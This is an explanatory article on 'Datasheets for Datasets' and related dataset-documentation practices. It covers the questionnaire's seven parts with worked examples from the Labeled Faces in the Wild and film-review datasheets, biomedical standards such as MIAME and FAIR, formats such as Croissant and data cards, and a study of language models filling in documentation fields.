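# Datasheets for Datasets: documenting machine-learning data in general, biomedical and genomic research

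## What is a datasheet for a dataset, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A datasheet for a dataset is a document that answers standard questions about why the dataset's makers created it, what it contains, how they gathered and processed the data, and what others should and should not do with it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every machine-learning dataset should come with one. They pointed out that the field relied on shared datasets but had no standard way to document them. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in December 2021. Medical and genomic researchers have since adapted the idea to their own data.

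### How a dataset shapes a model

A machine-learning model is a program that developers train on examples they have collected, instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example, called an instance, might be a chest scan, a patient record or a sequenced genome. Often an instance has a label, which is the answer the model is meant to learn, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The training procedure compares the model's output for a scan with that scan's label, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times. The developers then test the model on instances they held back from training and report the share it got right.

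Neither training nor testing checks the dataset against anything outside it. If the radiologists who labelled the scans made a systematic mistake, the model learns it, and if the labels on the held-back scans contain the same mistake, the model scores higher for repeating it.

To judge whether a dataset suits a particular job, an outsider therefore needs information that the scans alone may not reveal. This includes metadata, or data about the data, such as the date of a scan, the hospital and the make of the scanner. It also includes provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to them afterwards, including which cases they dropped and who wrote the labels.

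Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known set of photographs that researchers released in 2007, shows what can go wrong without a datasheet. It holds 13,233 pictures of faces from online news articles, and developers use it to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. People in the news are not representative of the general population. Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University estimated in 2014 that 77.5% of the people in the set were male and 8.47% were Black.

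Now suppose that a face-matching system is right 99% of the time for everyone else and 70% of the time for Black people. (These two accuracies are invented; the 8.47% is not.) The overall score is each group's accuracy weighted by its share of the test:

0.9153 × 0.99 + 0.0847 × 0.70 ≈ 0.965

A police force reads that a system is "96.5% accurate" and buys it for a city where half the residents are Black. The same calculation for that city gives an accuracy of 84.5%, so the error rate is more than four times as high. For Black residents, it is 30%. Some of those errors are false matches, which can put an innocent person under suspicion. The test score was correct for the population tested, but the police would be searching a different one.

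Gebru and colleagues were concerned about this kind of mismatch and about datasets that pass social prejudices on to the models trained on them. They named criminal justice, hiring, critical infrastructure and finance, but not medicine, as fields where the consequences could be especially severe.

### The comparison with electronic parts

The remedy and its name came from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component, however simple. An early draft of the proposal reprinted one for a small aluminium capacitor. It gives the operating range as −40°C to +85°C, the capacitance tolerance as ±20%, and a limit on how far the capacitance may drift after 2,000 hours at full working voltage and 85°C. Anyone who needs a capacitor for a 100°C engine compartment can quickly see that this one is unsuitable. Gebru and colleagues wanted the buyer of a face-matching system, or at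 least its developer, to be able to check the suitability of its data in the same way.

The analogy is weakest on testing, which gives an electronic datasheet its authority. According to *Typically Testing "Typical" in a Typical Manner* (2015), an explainer from the chip maker Analog Devices, manufacturers test the minimum and maximum values on a chip's datasheet unless a note states otherwise. The answers in a dataset's datasheet are mostly the creators' own reports, for example that a sample represents a country's population or that patients gave consent, and readers have no equivalent tests to rely on. Some questions ask how the creators validated a claim, but the answers are also self-reported.

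The contrast has limits, because component datasheets are less rigorous than the analogy suggests. According to the same explainer, "typical" values on a chip's datasheet are not tested. Manufacturers may also test a chip only at room temperature and describe its behaviour over the rest of the range as "guaranteed by design". James Bryant, for many years an applications manager at Analog Devices, describes a datasheet in the company's *Caveat Emptor!* as a compromise among people who want different things from it. The marketing manager plays down the drawbacks, the test engineer tries to replace maxima and minima with cheaper "typical" figures, and the lawyers want to leave no grounds for a lawsuit. Bryant adds that the document always contains some mistakes because the company always produces it in a hurry.

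By convention, a component datasheet has columns and footnotes that let an engineer work out which numbers somebody measured. A dataset's datasheet has no such columns, so it can mix careful counts and guesses in the same prose. The proposal's own trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, an early version, gives the number of people as 5,749 in one answer and 5,649 in a summary table. The larger figure is right (1,680 people with several pictures plus 4,069 with one). The error is harmless, but there was no test to catch it before it reached readers.

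Even with better testing, datasets would still differ from electronic components. A capacitor's temperature limit is the same in a radio as in a water pump, but whether a dataset is good enough depends on its use. Gebru and colleagues conceded that a dataset's creators cannot anticipate every use.

### What the proposal was for

"Datasheets for Datasets" addresses both dataset creators and dataset consumers. Creators gather, prepare and release data, and the questions are mainly meant to make them think about their assumptions, possible harms and the implications of using the data. Consumers choose datasets to train or test models or to do research, and a datasheet should give them enough information to choose well and avoid accidental misuse.

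A datasheet can meet one of these aims without meeting another. One compiled years later from old papers may serve a consumer well, but it comes too late to change how the data were collected. "Datasheets for Datasets" asks creators to read many of the questions before collecting any data. It also opposes automating the process, because creators would then not have to think through the answers themselves. Yet it accepts that the writer of a datasheet may not be the dataset's creator, as was the case with its own trial datasheets.

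Reproducibility was a secondary aim. Researchers who cannot access a dataset might use its datasheet to build another with similar characteristics and test whether a result still holds. This matters more for hospital records, which often cannot leave the hospital, than for film reviews. Datasheets were also meant to be useful to policy makers, journalists and the people whose data are in the set.

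"Datasheets for Datasets" claimed that datasheets had "the potential" to reduce bias but acknowledged that they were not a complete solution. Finding out whether a dataset treats groups unequally often requires knowing who belongs to which group, and creators may lack that information, sometimes because of privacy rules. For example, the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild released it without any breakdown by age, race or sex, and other researchers produced the figures above seven years later.

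### From draft to publication

The authors drew up the first list of questions from their own experience of datasets and the ways people misuse them. They tested it by writing datasheets for two existing datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had sorted into favourable and unfavourable. They chose these largely because the original documentation was exemplary. Even so, they could not find some of the answers. The early datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild lists "Unknown" for who collected the data, what they were paid and when they did it. Writing the datasheets also exposed gaps and redundancies in the questions, which the authors then revised.

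"Datasheets for Datasets" was posted publicly as a draft on 23 March 2018 and drew comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers. Around the same time, its authors gave the questions to product teams at two unnamed large US technology companies and helped some of them write datasheets. Watching the teams led to more changes in the questions than the trial datasets had. The authors reworded questions that people had answered with yes or no instead of a description, and they added a section on uses. They also deleted a section headed "Legal and Ethical Considerations", because teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were spread across the relevant stages of the work than when they were grouped together. This evidence comes from observing an unstated number of teams, not from an experiment, but it is plausible that busy people would be less likely to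 answer awkward questions presented all at once.

Lawyers also reviewed the text. On their advice, the authors removed every question that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and added factual questions instead. A dataset's creator now describes how people gave their consent and supplies the wording they agreed to, leaving the reader to work out whether that consent was legally sufficient. An intermediate draft also warned that a datasheet might expose an organisation to legal risk, but the published version omits the warning.

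After about two years of revision, Gebru and colleagues published "Datasheets for Datasets" in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. By then Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets in product teams, and researchers at Google had written a counterpart for models, the model card. The article reports this uptake and the feedback behind the questions, but it does not report any test of whether people choose better data when they have a datasheet.

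### What biology already had

Biologists had faced a version of this problem long before. A microarray is a small slide carrying thousands of spots of DNA. Researchers estimate how active each gene is by measuring how strongly material from a sample binds to each spot. The readings are relative, with no objective unit, and they mean little without a description of the tissue, the treatment and the processing. In *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001) complained that most public microarray data lacked the detail an independent party would need. They set out six categories of information that a published experiment had to disclose: the experimental design, the arrays, the samples, the procedure for applying samples to arrays, the measurements, and the controls used to make different arrays comparable. A later summary by the FGED Society,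 the now-closed body behind the standard, lists essentials ranging from the raw data files to the laboratory protocols.

Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reported that most scientific journals had made MIAME a condition of publication and that similar guidelines had followed for other technologies. But *MiMiR*, a paper on a platform for sharing microarray data, reported that the guidelines often weren't enforced and that most datasets in public repositories lacked the experimental detail needed for effective reuse. For *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, and failed with ten. The sample was small and came from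 one journal, and the main obstacle was missing data, which better documentation can't fix. But the discrepancies came mostly from incomplete annotation or incomplete accounts of the analysis, which MIAME was supposed to prevent.

The FAIR principles are broader. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, argued that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. For example, each dataset should have a permanent identifier, rich metadata in a searchable index and clear terms of use. Wilkinson and colleagues particularly wanted software, as well as people, to be able to find and use data. FAIR does not require open data, so a hospital can keep its records closed while publishing a full description of them and the rules for requesting access. The life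 sciences already had more than 600 standards for the content of data descriptions, and the principles were a guide for judging choices among them rather than another standard.

Scientists already documented their data before the datasheet was proposed, and an intermediate draft of the proposal cited MIAME among existing practices that a datasheet could absorb. The datasheet added questions about the people behind the data and the people whom the data might affect. These cover who paid for the dataset, what the workers who collected it earned, whether the people in it agreed and can change their minds, and which tasks nobody should use it for. MIAME's six parts cover what another scientist needs to check an experiment, and the FAIR principles cover what a person or a program needs to find and reuse data. A dataset could satisfy both and still be the wrong one for the job, with no warning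 in its documentation.

Datasheets also differ from MIAME in form. A datasheet is a questionnaire answered mostly in prose, whereas Brazma and colleagues stated that MIAME was not a "questionnaire" to fill in, and wanted to keep free text to a minimum so that software could search the records. Prose suits a document meant to make its writer think, but it is much harder for software to search or check.

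## What does a datasheet ask, and how is it filled in?

The published list has 50 questions in seven parts, which roughly follow a dataset from the reason for making it to its upkeep. Each part also ends with a prompt for any other comments, which brings the total to the usual count of 57. The version in *Communications of the ACM* numbers its entries from 1 to 57. Nine of the 50 questions apply only to data about people.

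| Part | Questions | Only for data about people | When to read and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | 0 | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | 3 | Read before collecting data, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 11 | 5 | Read before collecting data, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | 0 | Read before processing, answer afterwards |
| Uses | 5 | 0 | No set time |
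| Distribution | 6 | 0 | Answer before release |
| Maintenance | 7 | 1 | Answer before release |
| Total | 50 | 9 | |

Gebru and colleagues count any text a person wrote as data "about people", so the nine questions apply to film reviews as well as to patient records. Creators skip questions that don't apply to their data, but the total of 50 still understates the work because many entries combine several questions. For instance, a creator whose dataset relies on outside websites has to state in one answer whether those sites will stay up and unchanged, whether an archived copy exists, and what fees or licences apply.

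Older datasheets may not match this list. The January 2020 draft also included a question about the cost, energy use and carbon footprint of collecting the data, but Gebru and colleagues cut it before publication.

### The seven parts

Some of the examples here come from Gebru and colleagues' trial datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, which is useful because it contains both strong and weak answers. The answers about a hospital's chest scans are invented.

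The motivation questions ask why the dataset was made, who made it and for whom, and who paid for it. The answers help consumers judge how closely the dataset's original purpose matches their own, and whether a funder had an interest in the result. "For research purposes" is too vague to help with either. A more useful answer would be "To detect pneumonia in adults arriving at an emergency department, with money from the scanner's manufacturer". A children's hospital could then see that the dataset doesn't cover its patients, and anyone comparing makes of scanner would have a reason to be careful.

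Composition is the longest part. It starts with what an instance is, how many there are, whether they are raw data or derived from them, and what the labels mean. The sampling question probably matters most to a consumer. If the dataset is a sample, creators have to name the larger set, state whether the sample represents it, and describe how they checked. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, the answer is that the dataset does not contain all possible instances, followed by a remark about how the photographs relate to one another. This doesn't help a consumer decide whether people in the news resemble the people a camera will record. The breakdown by sex, race and age, which would have helped, appears several questions later.

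Other composition questions cover missing information, known errors and the recommended split between training and test data. The faces datasheet does better on these. Nobody in the training portion appears in the test portion, so a system can't score well just by remembering faces. The same precaution applies when a patient has several scans. The datasheet also refers to a public list of wrongly matched pairs and notes that an error in a newspaper caption would have produced a wrong name. People can act on these details, unlike a general warning that some labels may be incorrect.

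Two more composition questions, on confidential and on upsetting material, apply to every dataset. The last three are for data about people and cover which subgroups the dataset identifies and how large they are, whether individuals could be identified, and whether the data are sensitive. In the faces datasheet, the answer to the sensitivity question is that nothing is confidential because everything came from news stories. This answers the confidentiality question instead. A published photograph can still reveal its subject's race, which the sensitivity question lists as an example of sensitive data. A legal office using this answer to decide how carefully to protect the files would be misled.

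The collection questions help consumers decide how far to trust the measurements, and they help researchers who can't get the data build a similar dataset. Creators describe whether they observed each item directly, had people report it or inferred it from other data, and how they checked it. They also describe the instruments, the sampling method, the dates, any ethical review, and who collected the data and for what pay. An answer like "from hospital records" is nearly useless. A better one is "from two scanners of the same make, 2015 to 2019; software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and a radiologist checked 500 of them". From this, a hospital with a different make of scanner knows what to test, and all users know that the labels are two steps removed from the scans.

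Five collection questions apply only to data about people. They cover whether the creators got the data from the individuals or from someone else, whether they notified the individuals, whether the individuals consented and to what exact wording, whether they can withdraw consent, and whether anyone has analysed how the dataset might affect them. In the faces datasheet, the answer on notification is "Unknown", but the answer on withdrawing consent, two questions later, says that nobody explicitly told these people their pictures were going into a dataset. Someone who read only the notification answer would wrongly conclude that the authors didn't know.

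The preprocessing section has three questions: what the creators did to the data, whether they kept the raw version, and whether others can get the software they used. People who use the dataset need to know whether the processing removed something their task depends on. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag of words", a tally of the words without their order, which can't be used for tasks that depend on word order. The faces datasheet lists seven processing steps and gives the face-detection program's name, version and settings. Its closing comments add that the program left few faces seen from the side, above or below. Someone building a system for ceiling-mounted cameras could rule the dataset out on that basis, but not from a description like "We detected and cropped the faces".

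Under uses, creators list what people have already done with the data and what else they might do. They then describe anything in the dataset's make-up that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and name the tasks to avoid. The faces datasheet clearly rules out high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. Its only answer on harm is that the risk is minimal because the data were already public. That may be a fair point about the people in the photographs, but it doesn't address the people on whom someone later tries out the software, who are the concern in the question's own example of unfair treatment. The relevant facts (mostly men, mostly white, very few people under 20) appear at the very end, under "Any other comments". The catch-all prompts are therefore worth having, but a hurried reader looking for harms would check the uses section and be reassured.

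The distribution section covers who may have the data, how and when they can get it, and what licence, third-party restrictions or export controls apply. If the answer is only "Available on request", a company can't tell whether it may use the scans at all. A clearer answer would be "Universities only, after signing an agreement; no commercial use".

Consumers can use the maintenance answers to judge whether it is safe to build something lasting on the dataset. The answers cover who hosts it, whom to contact, where to find corrections, how the creators will announce updates, what happens to old versions and whether outsiders can contribute. One further question, for data about people, covers any limit on how long anyone may keep their data. The faces datasheet gives a contact address, a page of errata and a mailing list for changes. If the creators wrote only "the dataset may be updated",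 two teams could publish different scores without realising that they had used different versions of the data.

### The film reviews, worked through

The published version of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes one complete example, a datasheet for Pang and Lee's dataset of film reviews. Gebru and colleagues compiled the answers from public documents.

The best answer in it explains where the labels came from. The reviews were posts to an internet discussion group, and many gave the film a star rating. Software searched each review for the rating, used it to set the label and deleted it from the text so that a model couldn't simply read off the answer. Four or more stars out of five counted as positive, and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, the cutoffs were three or more and one or fewer. The creators discarded everything in between. A consumer can infer that the dataset contains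 no lukewarm reviews, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can handle mixed opinions. The datasheet also warns that the software sometimes missed half stars. A review giving one and a half stars out of four, if read as one, would be wrongly labelled negative.

Several shorter answers are also useful. The reviewers hold the copyright and there is no licence. The files are on one web page, with no permanent identifier or backup archive. Nobody should use a system trained on the reviews to make consequential decisions about people without further checks. Another answer describes the dataset as entirely self-contained, which turned out to be important. According to Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog post that reworks the original experiments, the online archive that supplied the reviews no longer exists, but the creators' own copy can still be downloaded.

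Six answers read "Unknown to the authors of the datasheet":

- whether the data might be confidential
- what tools or procedures the creators used to collect them, and how they validated these
- who collected them and for what pay
- when they collected them
- whether there was any ethical review
- whether export controls or other regulations apply

The 2020 draft had only "Unknown". The longer wording is better, because somebody else may know. Pang and Lee (2004) stated in *A Sentimental Education*, which the datasheet links to, that all the reviews dated from before 2002, and this answers half of the question about dates. The "unknown" on confidentiality is also odd, since the datasheet elsewhere describes the reviews as public posts. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same authors answered no to that question because the pictures came from public news sources. These entries are therefore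 a reason to write to Pang or Lee, whose web pages the datasheet supplies, and not proof that the information is lost. How much a gap matters also depends on the data. Not knowing whether there was an ethical review is a small worry for film reviews, but it could be a reason not to use a set of patient records.

Three more answers are "N/A" (not applicable). One makes sense because the reviewers never gave consent, as the datasheet states, so they had none to withdraw. But the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the reviewers did apply, because the authors define data about people to include text that people wrote. The answer should have been "no" or "unknown", and readers can't tell which from "N/A".

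Comparing the datasheet with other sources turns up several mistakes, which are harder to spot than missing answers. The datasheet dates version 2.0 of the dataset to 2014, although Pang and Lee were already using it in 2004. It names Pang and Lee of Cornell as the creators, but *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002), which introduced the data, had a third author, who worked at IBM. This omission matters because the question asks on whose behalf the creators were working. The datasheet gives 1,400 reviews for all the version 1 releases, whereas Skeptric counted 1,386 in version 1.1. A footnote mentions five sources but lists four, and the 2002 paper is not among them.

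Most of these slips are harmless, but the answer about sampling could mislead someone. According to the datasheet, the creators intended a random sample of reviews from the discussion group, with a limit on the number from any one author. The 2020 draft included the word "presumably" in that sentence, but the published version omits it, so a guess became a statement. Pang and colleagues described a different procedure. After filtering, they had 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews (63% positive), and they drew 700 of each at random to make the groups equal. Anyone who used the dataset to estimate how often reviewers like films would get 50% only because of this balancing. The datasheet doesn't mention it, and none of the 50 questions is directly about how many instances carry each label. That seems a real omission, since a set of scans in which exactly half the patients are ill would raise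 the same problem.

The answer on privacy is accurate but incomplete. According to the datasheet, the raw files contain reviewers' names and email addresses and the cleaned files do not. But the file name of each cleaned review includes the number of the matching raw file, and Skeptric used that number to retrieve the original pages, including the names, with a few lines of code. The question covers identifying people "in combination with other data", so the answer should have included the link between the two sets of files.

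Skeptric also found a review that gave Woody Allen's *Celebrity* three stars out of four but was labelled negative. Under the creators' rule it should have been positive, and a missed half star can't explain the error, because three whole stars are enough for a positive label. The datasheet's warning about labelling errors was correct, but it gives no error rate, so a consumer can't tell how many to expect.

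### Why the questions take the form they do

To discourage bare "yes" answers, which give a dataset's consumers nothing to evaluate, Gebru and colleagues mostly added a request to the end of the question. For example, "Is there a label?" continues with "If so, please provide a description." This works less well for "no" answers. By a count of the published list, 34 of the 50 questions still open in a way that invites a yes, a no or a choice between two options, and most of them require no explanation for a "no". Three answers in the film-review datasheet are just "No", including the one on whether the processing software is available. A few questions do require an explanation. Creators must say why a sample is unrepresentative, or why they won't check contributions from outsiders.

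Ethical and legal questions are spread across most of the list, which worked better with product teams than grouping them. Identifiability is under composition, consent and ethical review are under collection, unfair treatment is under uses, licences are under distribution, and limits on keeping people's data are under maintenance. This also means that a team planning its data collection sees the consent questions while it can still rewrite the consent form. But someone on an ethics committee has to piece together a judgement from five sections, and an answer can end up under the wrong question, as the faces datasheet shows.

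Asking for facts instead of legal judgements, as the lawyers advised, makes the questions easier to answer. A team that has to declare whether it complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, will either guess or call a lawyer, but it can easily paste in a consent form. Gebru and colleagues chose some of the composition questions with that law in mind. Facts are also more useful to readers in other countries, who can check the same consent wording against a different law. At least one question still calls for a legal judgement. It asks whether export controls "or other regulatory restrictions" apply, and it is one of the six that could not be answered for the film-review datasheet.

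### When to answer, and what to do when the data change

In the 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues recommended the simplest workflow, which is to read every question before collecting any data and then answer each part at the relevant stage. The published version spreads the reading out, as the table above shows. Reading the questions early gives creators time to change their plans. A hospital that considers how patients could withdraw before it recruits them can add a line to the consent form and set up a way to remove records. If the hospital first considers this a week before release, it may have to trace several thousand people or report that patients have no way to withdraw.

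Answering soon after each stage also records details that everyone on a project knows at the time but few can reconstruct ten years later, such as who collected the data, what they were paid and in which months they worked. The film-review datasheet lacks these kinds of details. Dataset creators have to answer the distribution and maintenance questions before sharing the data with anyone, including colleagues elsewhere in the same organisation. Gebru and colleagues accept that even a dataset's creators may be unable to answer every question, and they prefer an incomplete datasheet to none.

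All of this assumes that the dataset is eventually finished. For a dataset that changes only occasionally, Gebru and colleagues recommend issuing an updated datasheet with each new version. Their own example instead covers four releases of the film review dataset in a single document, so it gives a figure of 1,400 for a release with 1,386 reviews. Some answers go out of date even when the data don't change. The creators of the film review dataset kept a list of papers that had used it, but stopped updating the list in April 2012.

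Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that their questions and workflow may cause problems for datasets that change constantly, and they offer no procedure for such datasets. In a hospital database that gains records every few minutes, for example, the number of instances is soon wrong, the share of each age group drifts with the seasons, and there is no fixed version to attach a datasheet to. Answers about size, errors and subgroups might be out of date within a week, even if those about purpose, funding and hosting hold for years. The datasheet cannot double as a log of the changes either, because the 2020 draft ruled out using datasheets to track versions.

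One workaround is to freeze a dated copy of the data, write the datasheet for that copy, and have everyone who trains a model cite its date. This suits research, where others need the same data to repeat a result. It suits a working hospital system less well, because the frozen copy will not include later patients. Freezing also creates a conflict between two maintenance questions that creators have to answer: whether old versions will remain available, and whether there are limits on keeping people's data. If a patient withdraws after the freeze, the hospital can either leave the copy intact and keep records it should have deleted, or delete them and have a copy that no longer matches its datasheet.

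## How does a datasheet differ from other ways of describing a dataset, and can software write one?

The datasheet has several alternatives, most of which appeared between 2018 and 2022. They overlap a good deal and differ mainly in their intended readers and in how much of the work software can do.

### Data statements, labels and cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for language datasets. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, say data statements emphasize demographic representation, meaning whose language the data contain. The general datasheet is weak on this because its question about subgroups gives age and gender as examples, so the creators of a speech dataset could answer it without mentioning dialect. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, reviewed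 220 speech datasets and wrote extra questions to fill such gaps. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions to a datasheet where they apply.

The Dataset Nutrition Label copies the look of the label on a food packet. In the first version, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), a program builds the label from modules. It generates some of them from the data, such as charts of how pairs of variables relate, and asks a person to fill in the rest. In the second version, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), readers pick an intended use and see the information relevant to it. This would have helped readers of the faces datasheet find its breakdown by sex, race and age. But somebody has to decide in advance which uses to list and what matters for each.

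Google's data cards are for organisations where many people have a say over a dataset. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them over two years with 12 teams, who produced 22 cards (*Data Cards*, 2022). The template covers 31 themes in short blocks that run from overview to detail. Its intended readers include reviewers and policy staff who may never open the data, but not the general public, for whom Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a separate document. Gebru and colleagues called an early data card a "lightweight version of a datasheet", a description that hardly fits a template with 31 themes. One team took about 20 hours to write its card.

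A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its performance for different demographic groups. In the earlier face-matching example, a model card could have given the accuracy for Black people directly, if the developers had measured it. A reader would still need the datasheet to judge whether the test photographs resembled the ones the police would use.

| Format | Who writes it | Main readers | Form | Compared with a datasheet |
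|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset creators | Creators and consumers | 50 questions, mostly answered in prose | |
| Data statement | Creators of language data | People who work with language data | Prose | More on whose language it is; covers only language data |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | A person and a program together | People choosing data for a particular use | On-screen summary in modules | Adds computed charts; has less room for explanation |
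| Data card | The team producing the dataset | Engineers, reviewers, policy staff | Short blocks on 31 themes | Easier to skim and compare; not written for the public |
| Model card | Model developers | People deciding whether to use a model | Description with test results | Adds performance by group; describes the model, not the data |

### Descriptions that software can read

Croissant is a format for dataset descriptions that both people and software can read. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) divide each description into four layers: general information about the dataset, its files, the structure of its records, and what the records mean for machine learning (for instance, that one field is an image and another its label). The description is a text file in JSON-LD, a notation that pairs names with values and links the names to shared definitions on the web.

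MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a handful of fields, including the name, licence, creator, publication date and files. Its main example is a set of photographs with no people in them. The Croissant file gives the address of each archive, identifies the images inside, and links each image to the date it was taken, which is stored in a separate table. A program can then load the whole dataset without custom code.

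Croissant also partly addresses the problem of datasets that keep changing. A file can have a checksum, a string computed from its contents that changes if they do. The creators of a growing dataset mark it as "live" and leave the checksum off any file they are still updating. In the specification's example of daily share prices, only the files for finished years have checksums. A hospital could do the same with its records. If it later deleted a patient from a finished year, the checksum would no longer match, so anyone relying on that file could at least find out that it had changed.

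In early 2026, MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the format, announced version 1.1, which adds a structured record of provenance and tags for permitted uses, such as "General Research Use". According to MLCommons, an AI agent can use these tags to check automatically whether a proposed use is allowed, but somebody still has to read the consent form and choose the right tag.

The fields closest to a datasheet are in an extension for responsible AI. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) defines 20 of them, covering topics such as collection, labelling, known biases, sensitive information and upkeep. None is specifically for consent, ethical review or workers' pay, all of which have their own questions in a datasheet. All the fields except collection dates take ordinary text, even the number of labels per item.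 A program can therefore find the answer about bias easily, but it still has to interpret the text.

One of the sample files that Jain and colleagues published shows the limits of this. It describes ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, but its entry for known biases mentions safety ratings "for each conversation". This is almost certainly a copying error, because the phrase doesn't fit ROOTS but does fit another of their samples, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The file is still valid Croissant because the field only has to contain text.

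An RO-Crate is a package of research files with a JSON-LD file describing them. The description has entries for the package as a whole, the files in it, and things outside it, such as people and organisations. It can also record provenance and workflows. A crate of chest scans might hold the images, a table of diagnoses, a script and the datasheet, with a link recording that the script produced the table. Croissant is mostly for loading data into machine-learning programs, whereas an RO-Crate can describe almost any collection of research files and how they relate.

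Neither format contains Gebru and colleagues' questions as such. To make the questions machine-readable, someone has to write a schema, a formal list of fields that states what kind of value each takes and which are compulsory. Bridge2AI, a large US biomedical data programme, has done this in LinkML, a language for writing schemas. Most of the work is splitting up the questions. For example, "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" has to become several fields, and the designer has to decide which are numbers, which are choices from a list and which stay as prose.

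### One answer in two forms

Suppose that a hospital's datasheet explains its labels like this (the case is invented):

> Software took each diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. A radiologist then checked 500 of these diagnoses and found 40 errors. Most came from reports that said "cannot exclude pneumonia", which the software counted as pneumonia.

A structured version might be:

```yaml
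label_source: software
label_input: radiology_report
labels_checked: 500
labels_wrong: 40
```

The schema would limit `label_source` to a short list of options and require whole numbers for the two counts. If the hospital left the number of errors blank or wrote "a few", a checking program would reject the entry. A compulsory field would have exposed the missing error rate in the film-review datasheet. Software could also search thousands of datasets for chest-scan collections with a label error rate under 10%, and would find this one, whose rate is 8%.

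But the four fields leave out the last sentence of the prose, which was the most useful. The errors are concentrated in the doubtful cases, where a doctor would most want help. A model trained on these labels may learn to label every unclear scan as pneumonia, and a reader of the four fields would have no warning of this. The designer could add a field for the pattern of errors, but would have to think of it first. A comments box could also hold the information, but that would mean going back to prose. It is sensible to keep both versions, although somebody then has to make sure that they agree.

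### The argument over automation

Gebru and colleagues object to automating datasheets because it would spare creators the thinking. The best support for this objection comes from Google's data cards. One team had built a set of biographies to test how translation software handles gender. Writing the card made the team reconsider how it had selected the data, and outside experts who discussed it with them pointed out that gender was hard to establish from the biographies. The team then agreed to rely on gendered words in the text. This lengthened the project, but Pushkarna and colleagues think it produced a better dataset. However, they helped develop the cards and had no comparison team working without one.

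The case for automating datasheets is that most people won't write them. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet will always take time and that organisations would have to change their incentives to allow for it. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) report in *CroissantMiner* that people created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. At 20 hours each, documenting them would take 640,000 hours a month, or about 4,000 people working full time. That exaggerates the problem, since many of these datasets are surely too trivial to need full documentation, and 20 hours is a small part of the time a team spends building a serious dataset. But someone still has to find those hours, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

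Writing by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which led to "identical but inaccurate responses". Some wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer.

The objection is weak for older datasets, because their creators have already made their choices and may have moved on to other work. The datasheet for the film reviews was compiled from public documents, and a language model might do that kind of job for a few cents. The question is how accurate the result would be.

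### How well language models fill in the fields

Arda and colleagues published the most thorough test so far in October 2026. They tested how well language models could fill in 30 Croissant fields, ten general ones and the 20 for responsible AI, from the paper that introduced a dataset. To create reference answers, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the fields for 102 papers. Twenty-two volunteers then checked the drafts against the papers, with at least three people rating each answer. Another 500 papers have model-written answers that nobody checked.

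They ran 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Fixed rules scored the general fields, and another language model judged the rest as right, partly right or wrong. A system got no credit when it left out information the paper stated or supplied information the paper didn't state. Answers correctly left blank didn't count for or against a system, so the scores are not the share of all answers that were right.

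The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper and filling in every field in one go, scored 0.709 out of 1 and cost about 13 cents per paper. The worst scored 0.391. More elaborate designs, which split the job among several model calls or let the model work in steps, did worse with all three models tried both ways and usually cost more. With Sonnet 4.6, these designs left blank 11% to 15% of the responsible-AI fields that the paper answered, compared with 2.4% for the single reading. The largest loss came from the design that showed the model only selected passages.

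Results varied widely with the information sought. The best system scored 0.98 on intended uses and 0.94 on how the creators collected the data, but only 0.55 on the number of labels per item and 0.53 on sensitive information. It scored 0.42 on the licence, a simple fact, but only 22 of the 88 papers gave one, and any licence the system supplied for the other 66 counted as an error.

Some of the trouble comes from ambiguous fields. The volunteers' agreement on a dataset's "publisher" was slightly worse than chance, because some took it to mean the website hosting the data, some the journal or conference, and some the authors' institution. These differences make the field useless for comparing datasets.

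The bigger limit is that the papers leave out much of the information. In the checked set, 28% of all the answers were missing from the papers, rising to 36% for the responsible-AI fields. Only 43% of the papers described the people who did the labelling, 26% gave the collection dates and 13% dealt with missing data. Better models will probably raise the scores, but they can't extract information that the papers don't contain. In the same tests, a family of Qwen models improved from 0.376 to 0.528 as they grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

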